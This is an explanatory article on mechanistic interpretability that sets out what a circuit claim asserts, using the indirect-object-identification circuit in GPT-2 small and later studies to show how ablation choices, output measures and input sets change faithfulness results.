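# What a Circuit Explanation Claims: Choosing the Output, the Inputs and the Standard of Equivalence

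## Circuits, ablation and the parts of a circuit claim

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by studying the computations inside it. Much of their work goes into finding circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to its discoverers, accounts for some behaviour, such as adding two numbers or closing a quotation mark. The most studied circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which reports that 26 attention heads perform indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. OpenAI released this model in 2019, and its 124 million parameters make it tiny by present standards.

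The claim that 26 heads perform the task is too incomplete to be true or false. "Perform" could mean that the heads get the right answer, that they give the same answer as the whole model, or that they work by a particular method. The claim also doesn't specify which prompts count or what happens to the model's other 118 heads in the meantime. The number of heads depends on these details too. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) applies its own criterion of sufficiency to the same model and task and finds that three heads are enough, which doesn't contradict the count of 26 because the two counts measure different things.

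### The network as a graph

GPT-2 small takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, which is a raw score for that token coming next. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the difference between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities.

In between, the model keeps a list of 768 numbers at each token position, which researchers call the residual stream. Twelve layers update it in turn, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron). An attention head brings information to the current position by taking a weighted mixture of information from that position and earlier ones. Researchers say that the head "attends" to the positions with large weights. An MLP transforms the numbers at each position separately. Heads and MLPs both add their results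 to the stream, so apart from some rescaling steps, the stream at any layer is the initial input plus everything that earlier components have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

Because of this additive structure, it is natural to draw the network as a graph. The components are the nodes, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that can read its output. A circuit is a subgraph. The researcher chooses how finely to draw the graph. A node can be a head, a head at one token position, or a single neuron. Wang and colleagues used heads at particular positions, and their circuit contains 1.1 percent of all head-position pairs.

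### Three ways to switch a component off

A subgraph can't run on its own, since its nodes take input from the rest of the network. So researchers use a method called ablation, in which they run the whole network and overwrite the activity of everything outside the circuit. There are three common choices for the replacement activity.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. It is the simplest method, but Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value, because a component may output roughly the same non-zero amount on every input and later components may depend on that constant.

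In mean ablation, the researcher runs the model on a reference set of prompts, averages the component's outputs across them, and substitutes that average for the component's usual output. The average keeps only what the component's outputs have in common across the reference set. If every reference prompt calls for a name at the end, the average preserves the information that a name comes next, but not which name.

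In resample ablation, the researcher replaces a component's activity with its activity on one other prompt, rather than with an average. The other prompt is usually a near-copy of the prompt under study with the crucial feature altered. The component then holds a value that it actually takes on some input.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices for an ablation experiment, including the replacement value, whether to overwrite nodes or edges, and at which token positions. It compares seven well-known studies in a table and finds that no two made the same combination of choices. It also argues that the choice of ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to solve.

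### The task and the published circuit

An example of an indirect object identification (IOI) prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The subject, John, occurs twice in the prompt, and the indirect object, Mary, occurs once. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in first names, places and objects at random. If A is the indirect object and B is the subject, the names in the example follow the order ABBA, including the answer. Swapping the first two names gives BABA, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".

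The mean ablation used averages over ABC prompts, which fill the same templates as the IOI prompts with three different names. Miller and colleagues give the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name repeats, so there is no single right answer. Some name occurs twice in every ordinary IOI prompt, so averaging over those prompts would have preserved that information and passed it to the circuit.

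Across 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the other name, and that the right name scored higher 99.3 percent of the time. This measure counts a prompt as solved even if the model gives "the" a higher probability than either name. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, let the model write its own continuation and got 92 percent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 percent. So even a claim that the full model performs the task must specify the prompts and the scoring.

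The circuit described in the work of 2022 and 2023 roughly lists the names, removes any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. At the second "John", several heads in the early and middle layers detect that the name has occurred before. Four "S-inhibition" heads carry this information to the end of the prompt, where they steer later heads away from John. Three "name mover" heads then attend mostly to Mary and copy her name to the output, while two "negative name movers" lower the logit of the name they attend to. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that McDougall and colleagues identified one of these negative name movers, head 10.7 (head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero), as a copy-suppression head. Eight backup heads take over the copying when researchers ablate the main name movers.

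This account omits the MLPs because Wang and colleagues left all of them running. When they knocked out every MLP after the first layer, the average logit difference fell to −1.1, which puts the wrong name ahead on average. The heads need the MLPs to do the task, which the one-sentence version also omits.

### The general form of a circuit claim

A complete claim has five slots. Take inputs from a set D. Run the network with an ablation rule a overwriting everything outside the circuit C. Keep only the part of the output that the claim concerns. That part then stands in some stated relation R to the same part of the full model's output:

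$$\pi(C_a(x)) \;\; R \;\; \pi(M(x)) \qquad \text{for } x \text{ in } D$$

Here M(x) is the output of the untouched model on input x, and C_a(x) is the output under ablation. The output projection π is the part or summary of the output under discussion. D is usually a task distribution, meaning a set of inputs with their frequencies. The equivalence notion R is the rule for what counts as agreement, and it can apply to each input separately or to averages over all of D. The five choices together are the claim's specification. Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit reproduces the model once the other choices are fixed.

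There are at least two published ways to specify the parts of a circuit claim for IOI, the original and the one in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023). The latter uses an algorithm called ACDC, which works backwards from the output and deletes every edge whose removal makes little difference.

| Slot | Manual circuit, 2022 | ACDC circuit, 2023 |
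|---|---|---|
| Circuit C | 26 heads at stated token positions, with all MLPs left on | Edges between heads and MLPs |
| Inputs D | Two-name prompts from 15 templates | A set of IOI prompts |
| Ablation a | Mean over ABC prompts of the same template | Activity from one matched, corrupted prompt |
| Output projection π | Logit of the right name minus logit of the other name | Probabilities of all possible next tokens |
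| Relation R | The two averages are close (they differ by 0.46, against 3.56 for the model) | The average KL divergence is low |

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are the same. In the IOI run that Conmy and colleagues show, every head that ACDC kept was already among the 26. The two efforts found overlapping components, but their claims about those components differ, and some arithmetic shows that neither claim implies the other.

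A circuit can match the full model on logit difference but do badly on KL divergence, or the reverse. Suppose that on some prompt the model gives "Mary" a probability of 49 percent and "John" 1.4 percent, a ratio of 35 to 1 and a logit difference of about 3.56. A circuit that gives Mary 7 percent and John 0.2 percent, and spreads the rest over other words, has the same logit difference, although it would rarely produce either name. The KL divergence is at least 0.67. Another circuit keeps Mary at 49 percent but gives John 0.5 percent, with the small remainder spread evenly among the other words. The KL divergence is now only about 0.005, but the logit difference is 1.03 higher than the model's, more than twice the gap between the 26 heads and the model.

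This varies only the output projection and the relation. Sheng and Fu (2026) point out more generally, in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, that preserving a behaviour does not identify a unique circuit, so researchers have to state what they extracted and how they compared it.

### Model, right answer, reference program

Both columns of the table compare the circuit with the model. Much circuit research compares it with something else, but often still uses the word "faithfulness." Mueller and colleagues observe that the term has been used for two goals: finding the components that help a model do well at a task, and finding every component that affects its behavior, whether it helps or hurts performance. They split faithfulness into two metrics, one for each goal.

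Whether removing the negative name movers improves the circuit depends on the target. Removing both from the 26-head circuit raises its average logit difference from about 3.1 to 4.07, according to figures from Wang and colleagues. This is a clear improvement if the target is the right answer. But the model's own average is 3.56, so as a match to the model, the circuit goes from 0.46 too low to 0.51 too high and loses two heads that the model uses.

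The difference between the two targets is clearer on the prompts the model gets wrong. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) made GPT-2 small choose between the two names on 100,000 IOI prompts, and it chose wrongly on 884. They then ran the 26-head circuit with mean ablation. The circuit agreed with the model on 99.5 percent of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2 percent of those it got wrong. Since there were only two names to choose from, the circuit gave the right answer on about 85 percent of the prompts the model got wrong. The circuit solves IOI problems well, but as an explanation of GPT-2 small it misses most of what the model does when it fails. This problem doesn't show up in a score based on average logit difference, on which the circuit recovered 95.6 percent of the model's performance.

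A third possible target is a reference program, a short symbolic program that specifies what the circuit is supposed to compute. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) uses separate conditions for the model and the program. One requires the circuit to make the same choice as the model on every input in a declared domain, and the other requires it to make the same choice as the program. Somani calls a circuit fitted only to the program a "task circuit", and the unmodified model may well work differently.

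For IOI, the reference program is a three-step procedure that strikes out repeated names. It always gives the right answer on ordinary IOI prompts, because they contain exactly one name that doesn't repeat. No experiment that uses only those prompts can show whether a circuit follows the program or just gets the right answer.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore tried prompts on which the two differ. They took the usual sentence about John and Mary at the store and inserted the words "Mary was happy" just before John hands over the drink. Both names now occur twice, so the program removes both and has nothing left to output, though any reader would still say "Mary". The full model usually still gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John", but the average difference is smaller than before, at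 2.118. The 26-head circuit's difference was 2.722, or 1.285 times the model's. Nainani and colleagues traced the excess to the ablation, which had cut the paths the circuit needed to detect the second "Mary", so it could detect only that "John" was repeated. On these prompts, then, the heads do perform indirect object identification if that means favouring the right name, but they don't reproduce the model's logit difference, and the program they are supposed to implement gives no answer.

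## Which part of the output is explained

Most of the figures so far for the 26-head circuit use only two of GPT-2 small's roughly 50,000 logits, the ones for the two names. The right name nearly always scores higher than the other one, but according to Wang and colleagues its average probability is only 49 percent. The other name gets very little of the rest, so on average about half of the model's probability goes to words that a comparison between Mary and John leaves out.

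Whether this matters depends on what researchers want the circuit to explain, which they settle by choosing an output projection.

### Five projections in use

The logit of token t is z(t) and its probability is p(t), with a subscript M for the full model and C for the circuit.

The most inclusive projection is the full next-token distribution. Conmy and colleagues compare the model's distribution with the circuit's by KL divergence:

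$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_M \,\|\, p_C) = \sum_t p_M(t)\,\ln\frac{p_M(t)}{p_C(t)}$$

KL divergence compares the circuit's and the model's output probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Conmy and colleagues like this measure partly because it works for any next-token task, without anyone having to specify right and wrong answers. It also penalises every deviation from the model's output, whereas a circuit's logit difference can rise above the model's as easily as fall below it. When they had an early version of ACDC maximise the logit difference on IOI, the value ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run, compared with about 3.55 for the full model.

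However, KL divergence also picks up differences that nobody is trying to explain, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out. Rounding errors are also a problem. Algorithms like ACDC score an edge by how much the KL divergence changes when they ablate it, and most edges barely change it. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) finds that rounding errors corrupt many scores below about one in a million and make some negative, which is mathematically impossible. This changes which minor edges pass a cutoff but has little effect on the ranking of the edges with the largest scores.

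The logit difference is much narrower:

$$z(\text{right answer}) - z(\text{wrong answer})$$

The logit difference between Mary and John ignores all other words, along with anything that raises or lowers both logits equally. Heimersheim and Nanda count this as an advantage. Some of the model's components detect that a name should come next, which raises both logits, and the subtraction removes this effect. The logit difference is also close to additive. A head that always lowers the repeated name's logit by 1 adds 1 to the difference, whatever the other heads do. Probabilities aren't additive in this way. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The main pitfall is that the difference can grow because the wrong answer's logit fell, which crude damage to the network can cause.

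Some tasks have many wrong answers. For three-letter acronyms, *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) subtracts the logit of the highest-scoring wrong capital letter from the correct letter's logit. GPT-2 averages 2.22 on this measure, and a difference of that size makes the correct letter about nine times as probable as the wrong one.

When there are many right answers as well, researchers often use a probability difference. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit continuation above 32 is valid. If s stands for the last two digits of the start year, the score is

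$$\sum_{y > s} p(y) \;-\; \sum_{y \le s} p(y)$$

The full model scored 81.7 percent and the circuit 72.7 percent, so the circuit recovered about 89 percent of the model's score. But the score doesn't depend on how the model spreads its probability among the valid years. A model that always answered "99" would get a perfect score without using the start year at all. Hanna and colleagues also measured how sharply the probability jumps at the start year, p(s+1) − p(s−1). On this measure the circuit scored 8 percent and the model 6 percent, so the circuit has a sharper cutoff even though it is worse at separating valid years from invalid ones overall.

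The other two projections keep only the winning token:

$$\arg\max_{t \in V} z(t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \arg\max_{k \in K(x)} z(k)$$

The output being explained can be the top-scoring token, either in the whole vocabulary V or in a candidate set K(x), a short list of tokens whose scores the researcher compares for prompt x. The top token in V is the one the model would write if it always took the most probable token. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses it to check simplified replacement models against the originals. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the replacement's top token matched the original's 98.7 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues use candidate sets. Either method ignores the margin, so a lead of 0.01 logits counts the same as a lead of 10.

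### A three-word example

Suppose the vocabulary had only three words. On some prompt, the model's logits are 5 for "Mary", 2 for "John" and 4 for "the", while the circuit's are 3, 0 and 6. The circuit's logits are 2 lower for both names and 2 higher for "the".

The logit difference is 3 for the model and 3 for the circuit, so by that measure the circuit recovers everything. If the candidate set contains just the two names, the choice is also the same. The probabilities look very different:

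| Word | Model | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | 70.5% | 4.7% |
| John | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| the | 25.9% | 95.0% |

The model would write "Mary" and the circuit would write "the". To get the KL divergence, take the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability and the circuit's. This is 2.70 for each name and −1.30 for "the". Then weight each by the model's probability:

$$0.705 \times 2.70 + 0.035 \times 2.70 + 0.259 \times (-1.30) \approx 1.66$$

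The answer is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It also depends on the order of the two distributions, and weighting by the circuit's probabilities instead of the model's gives 1.10.

| Output projection | What it ignores | Result in the example | A study that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution, by KL divergence | Nothing, though words that the model considers unlikely usually count for little | 1.66 nats apart | Conmy and colleagues |
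| Logit difference | Other words, and any shift common to both answers | 3 for both | Wang and colleagues |
| Probability difference | How probability is spread within each group of answers | 0.67 for the model, 0.045 for the circuit | Hanna and colleagues |
| Top choice, whole vocabulary | Margins and all runners-up | "Mary" for the model, "the" for the circuit | *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* |
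| Top choice, candidate set | Margins and all words outside the set | "Mary" for both | Zhang and colleagues |

Adding "the" to the candidate set would turn the agreement in the last row into a disagreement. The claim therefore includes the list of candidates as well as the list of heads.

### Faithfulness as a fraction

Raw scores are hard to compare across tasks, so researchers often convert them into a fraction. Let m be the average score on the chosen projection, usually a logit difference. Mueller and colleagues define normalised faithfulness as

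$$F = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where ∅ is the empty circuit, which is what remains when the researcher ablates every component. A value of 0 means that the circuit scores no higher than the empty one, and 1 means that it scores the same as the full model. If the empty circuit has no preference between the names in the three-word example, F is 1 when m is the logit difference and about 0.07 when m is the probability difference.

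F can exceed 1. This happens whenever the circuit scores higher than the model, which is easy to achieve by leaving out components that lower the score, such as the negative name movers. Under mean ablation on IOI, Zhang and colleagues measured an F of 1.167 for a circuit from ACDC and 1.486 for circuits from Edge Pruning, a method that learns which edges to keep. A circuit that describes the model accurately should have an F close to 1, so both values are too high, and 1.486 is much too high.

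Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem, because a circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can appear to recover the model's full performance. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov avoid part of the problem in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) by ranking edges on the absolute size of their effects. They note that choosing the most helpful edges would give a better-performing circuit but would leave out edges that matter because they reduce performance.

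Mueller and colleagues instead compute two summaries across circuits of different sizes. If C_k is a circuit with a fraction k of the model's edges, they are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - F(C_k)|\,dk$$

Overshooting raises CPR, where higher is better. It also raises CMD, where the ideal is 0.

Extreme values of F can also come from a small denominator. If the model scores 0.1 above the empty circuit on some prompt and the circuit scores 0.3 above it, F is 3, although the model's and the circuit's scores differ by only 0.2. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) argues that most of the extremely poor scores on individual prompts result from small denominators and don't indicate a defective circuit.

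### Narrow or wide

The main reason to keep a projection narrow is that a language model does many things at once. To continue an IOI prompt, GPT-2 small has to keep the sentence grammatical, estimate whether a name is likely, and select the name. Conmy and colleagues argue that a circuit for a clearly defined behaviour is easier to interpret than a mixture of circuits for a vague one. In the three-word example, whatever raised "the" may have nothing to do with distinguishing Mary from John, and a researcher studying that distinction can reasonably ignore it. Narrow claims are also easier to prove. Somani's verified quotation-mark circuit, for example, only has to pick the right one of two tokens.

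But people describe the results more broadly. A reader who learns that a circuit "performs indirect object identification" will probably assume that it outputs the indirect object, though the circuit in the example would do so less than 5 percent of the time. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) recommends looking at probabilities as well as logits for a similar reason, since they show where an answer ranks among all the words the model could write.

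Behaviour outside the projection can also be systematic. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* let GPT-2 small write any word and counted a prompt as failed unless the right name came first. The model failed on 42 of 45 prompts when the object was "the keys", but on only 19 of 255 with the seven other objects. If the model continues "gave the keys to" with "the", the prompt counts as a failure, even if the model scores the right name, Mary, far above John. Many of the failures are probably of this kind, because GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name on less than 1 percent of similar prompts. A circuit for choosing between the names can't explain such a failure, because the model succeeds on the projection the circuit explains.

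Scores that subtract the wrong answer's value from the right answer's also don't clearly separate how well a circuit does the task from how closely it matches the model. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) uses "faithfulness" only for matching the model, but the two are hard to tell apart when the model answers correctly, as it does on nearly all IOI prompts.

### Agreement on the model's mistakes

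This is why Zhang and colleagues scored the model's mistakes separately, for other circuits and tasks as well as for the 26 heads on IOI. Let y(x) be the right answer to prompt x, and let ŷ_M(x) and ŷ_C(x) be the top choices of the model and the circuit within the candidate set. They measure

$$A_{\mathrm{ok}} = \Pr[\hat y_C = \hat y_M \mid \hat y_M = y] \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_{\mathrm{err}} = \Pr[\hat y_C = \hat y_M \mid \hat y_M \neq y]$$

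To count towards A_err, the circuit has to give the same wrong answer as the model. A different wrong answer doesn't count.

The candidate set for IOI consists of the two names. The experiments also cover Docstring, a task in which a small four-layer model fills in the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. Docstring has 14 candidates, and the model is wrong on 3,536 of 10,000 test prompts. The table gives the results under mean ablation. EAP-IG, the method of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, uses gradients to estimate the importance of edges.

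| Task | Circuit | Size | Faithfulness F | A_ok | A_err |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Manual | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| IOI | ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| IOI | EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| IOI | Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| Docstring | Manual | 8 heads | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Docstring | ACDC | 129 edges | 0.729 | 67.7% | 53.3% |
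| Docstring | ACDC, higher threshold | 52 edges | 0.990 | 74.8% | 37.2% |
| Docstring | EAP-IG | 500 edges | 0.651 | 65.6% | 69.4% |

On IOI, the circuits agree with GPT-2 small on 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the prompts it gets right (A_ok) and 11.4 to 41.7 percent of those it gets wrong (A_err). Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half of the errors. A program that always gave the right name would score 100 percent on A_ok and 0 on A_err, and three of the four circuits are much closer to that program than to GPT-2 small. The criticism that these circuits describe competence at the task therefore seems fair to me.

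The Docstring results are less clear-cut, but the faithfulness score F is a poor guide there too. The two circuits with F within 0.02 of 1 reproduce about 36 percent of the model's errors. The two with much worse F reproduce 53 and 69 percent, though they also fail to reproduce some of the model's correct answers.

The benchmark from Mueller and colleagues offers larger models and more mistakes to study. Zhang and colleagues used it for six combinations of model and task, covering multiple-choice science questions and subtraction. On the harder set of science questions, Gemma-2 2B gave wrong answers to 38.4 percent of the prompts used to find the circuit. A circuit containing 1 percent of the model's edges preserved 80.3 percent of the model's right choices and 54.4 percent of its wrong ones. The summary scores for the same model and questions were still nearly ideal, with a CPR of 1.0017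 and a CMD of 0.0547.

Gemma's results are also evidence against the simplest explanation, that errors are too rare to affect the search. Rarity may still be part of the explanation on IOI, where errors make up about 1 percent of the prompts. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in an ACDC search, A_err rose from 9.3 to 37.0 percent, but A_ok fell from 98.7 to 91.0 percent.

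Another possibility is that the model's mistakes are mostly close calls. If Mary trails John by 0.1 logits, a slight disturbance will reverse the choice, and any circuit disturbs the network. To test this, Zhang and colleagues looked for a correct prompt to pair with each IOI error, requiring the gap between the model's top two candidates to match within 0.1 logits. They found matches for 805 of the 884 errors. In these pairs, the manual circuit still agreed with the model on 94.9 percent of the correct prompts but only 14.8 percent of the errors, so close calls explain very little of the gap on IOI.

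Close calls explain more of the gap in other settings. For Meta's Llama-3.1 8B on the harder science questions, with 2 percent of the edges, agreement on prompts the model answers correctly drops from 80.0 to 46.7 percent after matching, below the 54.9 percent for prompts it gets wrong. The circuit doesn't seem to favour right answers in that setting. It disagrees with the model on close calls, whether the model is right or wrong. Gemma's results on the easier questions fall in between, with a gap of 15 to 21 points remaining at three of the larger circuit sizes.

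### Why a wider projection doesn't fix it

Comparing the whole output distribution does not ensure that a circuit reproduces the model's errors. Three of the four IOI circuits in the table come from searches (ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning) that minimised the KL divergence from the model's full output, with no reward for the right answer, and these circuits still miss most of the errors. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the ablated components with constants fitted to minimise KL divergence. The share of errors that the manual circuit reproduced fell from 15.2 to 10.0 percent.

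Suppose the model gives John 26 percent and Mary 24 percent, and the circuit swaps the two. The top answer changes from John to Mary, but the KL divergence is only 0.0016 nats, too small to notice in an average over thousands of prompts. This explains how a circuit can have a low KL divergence and still miss the model's errors, but not why the circuits lean so heavily towards the right name.

Zhang and colleagues searched what the 26-head circuit leaves out for attention heads to restore, each at a particular kind of position in the prompt, and settled on 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong, these raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2 to 75.1 percent. A_ok, the share of correct answers reproduced, fell by 0.41 percentage points to 98.93 percent. The larger circuit therefore reproduced 137 more of the model's errors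 and 106 fewer of its correct answers.

Adding almost anything would produce some of this improvement. Random additions of the same structure reproduced between 17 and 41 percent of the errors, with a median of 29. Zhang and colleagues reproduced 20.4 percent by shifting the original circuit's output towards the wrong name, with the shift sized to lose about the same number of correct answers. All of these figures are far below 75 percent.

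The restored heads carry information that is missing from the standard account of IOI. In one example, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital, Courtney "gave a bone to", and the model wrongly scores Courtney above Sara. Some of the restored heads bring in information about the object, which changes what the S-inhibition heads pass on, and the name movers then attend to the wrong name. Zhang and colleagues replaced the content that the restored heads read from the object's position with the content for "snack". This restored the right answer on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. Separately, five heads in the first layer change how the model represents the right name before later heads look it up. Transferring this change alone to the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

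So the object affects even the choice between the two names, and a narrow projection was enough to discover this. The narrowness helped, because with only two candidates every mistake is unambiguous, and the researchers could trace each one to a shift in a single logit difference. I would therefore keep the narrow projection for this kind of work and stop judging circuits by their average score.

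A claim about the choice between names then has to cover the wrong choices too, which takes a bigger circuit. The original circuit restores 26 head outputs on a typical prompt, and the 63 additions restore about 62 more. The expanded circuit is more than three times as large as the original and still misses a quarter of the errors.

Zhang and colleagues call reproducing errors necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. They took a circuit for the harder science questions in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, and added a fixed bonus or penalty to the score for each answer letter. On 169 held-out questions, A_err rose from 38.5 to 62.8 percent and A_ok from 59.3 to 70.3 percent, although these adjustments contain no information about how the model arrives at its answers.

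## Which inputs the explanation covers

Zhang and colleagues could explain some of GPT-2 small's mistakes only because they kept those mistakes in the data. Their search for missing heads used 60,000 IOI prompts, and the model gets 640 of these wrong. A researcher who only cares how the model succeeds might reasonably drop those 640, and the original 26 heads would then look nearly complete. So whether a circuit looks complete can depend on the choice of inputs D, which the task's name doesn't specify.

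### Four things called a task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe a task in circuit research as a human concept that nobody specifies formally. A dataset of example prompts stands in for it. Between the concept and the dataset there are two more things that people call "the task":

| Meaning | For IOI | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
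| Concept | Naming the recipient in a sentence about giving | Nothing exact, since people judge new cases as they come |
| Dataset | 60,000 particular prompts | The prompts that the researcher ran |
| Task distribution | Random names in listed templates, half ABBA and half BABA | How much each kind of prompt counts |
| Declared domain | Every prompt that the listed templates and names can produce | Where a counterexample could come from |

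*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives an explicit distribution for IOI, an equal mix of ABBA and BABA prompts built from listed templates, names and objects. The eight objects are ring, kiss, bone, basketball, computer, necklace, drink and snack. "Keys" isn't on the list, so an experiment that used it would leave out the object that accounted for most of GPT-2 small's failures when the model could output any word.

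A circuit's average agreement with the model depends on how often each kind of prompt appears, as well as on which kinds are included. Suppose a circuit makes the same choice as the model on 99 percent of BABA prompts but only 60 percent of ABBA prompts. It agrees with the model on 79.5 percent of an even mix, and on 95.1 percent of a mix with nine BABA prompts for every ABBA prompt. The claim that the circuit and model always agree over a declared domain containing both orders is false, because a declared domain has no frequencies and the claim allows no exceptions.

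Something similar happens in real data. Rai and colleagues extracted a circuit for GPT-2 small from IOI prompts in both name orders. The circuit's faithfulness is 0.76 on BABA prompts, 0.40 on ABBA prompts and 0.73 on the pooled test set. The BABA prompts evidently dominate the pooled score, so a reader who saw only that score would not know that faithfulness is much lower on ABBA prompts.

### From the dataset to the named task

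A circuit found using a dataset is evidence about that dataset first. Researchers can use held-out prompts to check whether the claim extends to the distribution the dataset was sampled from. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, split their 60,000 prompts so that no pair of names appears in both the training and the validation set. This tests whether a finding carries over to new pairs of names, but not whether it carries over to new sentence templates.

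Extending the explanation from the distribution to the named task assumes that the model follows the same steps from prompt to answer on prompts outside the distribution. Held-out prompts from the same templates can't test this assumption, and there is some evidence against it.

Wu and colleagues extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts, in which GPT-2 small has to choose a singular or plural verb after a phrase such as "The book on the table". They compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The prompt templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Because people can phrase a task in endless ways, Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a comprehensive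 circuit for a task. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to use fewer connections, and found no clear sign that this training makes the templates share a circuit.

IOI prompts also fall into groups. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced one circuit per prompt and found that GPT-2's circuits depend heavily on the order of the names, while the circuits of Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, depend more on small changes of wording. They also examined the information that passes between heads, and found that the same head can receive different signals in different groups of prompts. A model can therefore use the same components on two prompts but compute the answers in different ways.

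### One circuit for two tasks

Most automated circuit searches can't detect whether a model uses different mechanisms on different prompts. They score every edge on every prompt, average the scores over the dataset, and keep the edges with the largest averages. If the model uses one mechanism on half of the prompts and another on the other half, both contribute to the average, and the search still returns one circuit.

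Rai and colleagues tested the effect of mixing prompts from largely unrelated tasks. One task was addition, as in "10 + 50 =". Another was entity binding, in which the prompt lists the object in each box and the model has to name the object in one of them. They used EAP-IG to find circuits with 5 percent of the edges in Llama-3.1 8B, each from 600 prompts, and measured normalised faithfulness on 200 held-out prompts per task.

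| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task. The addition circuit does worse on entity binding than the empty circuit, so its score there is negative. But the circuit from the mixture, with the same number of edges, matches the addition circuit on addition and does better than the entity-binding circuit on entity binding. A reader could not tell from its two scores that it covers two unrelated tasks.

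The mixed circuit appears to be a combination of the other two. Of its edges, 28 percent appear in both single-task circuits, 15 percent only in the addition circuit, 55 percent only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2 percent in neither. Since all three circuits are about the same size, the mixed circuit leaves out more than half of the addition circuit's edges, yet it scores no lower on addition. Many of the edges a search selects for a task are evidently not needed for it.

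The result held for all ten combinations of model and task pair that Rai and colleagues tested with EAP-IG. The mixture doesn't have to be even. In GPT-2 small, they mixed IOI with sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeating list of names. Once IOI made up 30 percent of the prompts, the mixed circuit was 88 percent as faithful on IOI as a circuit found on IOI alone. With EAP, a cruder method based on gradients, two of nine combinations didn't show the effect. In one of them, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding, so it was more or less a circuit for addition. Mixing can therefore happen without affecting the faithfulness score, but it doesn't always happen.

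The mixed circuit can still be an accurate account of the mixed dataset, but reading it as one mechanism would be a mistake.

### Variants of a single task

Prompts with the same task name may already form a mixture. This is more worrying than the possibility of mixing addition with entity binding, which few researchers would do by accident. To investigate, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Some IOI variants had three people instead of two, or "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names. Some entity-binding variants listed eight objects in eight boxes and differed only in which box the question was about.

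They then ran transfer tests, in which a circuit found on one set of inputs has to account for the model on another. Let C_i be the circuit from variant i and D_j the test prompts of variant j. The shortfall is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = F(C_j, D_j) - F(C_i, D_j)$$

This is how much worse the foreign circuit does than the variant's own circuit on the same prompts. Transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than the variation that Rai and colleagues got by resampling the test prompts, typically around 6 points on a scale where 100 points is perfect faithfulness. Across three models they compared 136 pairs of variants:

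| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

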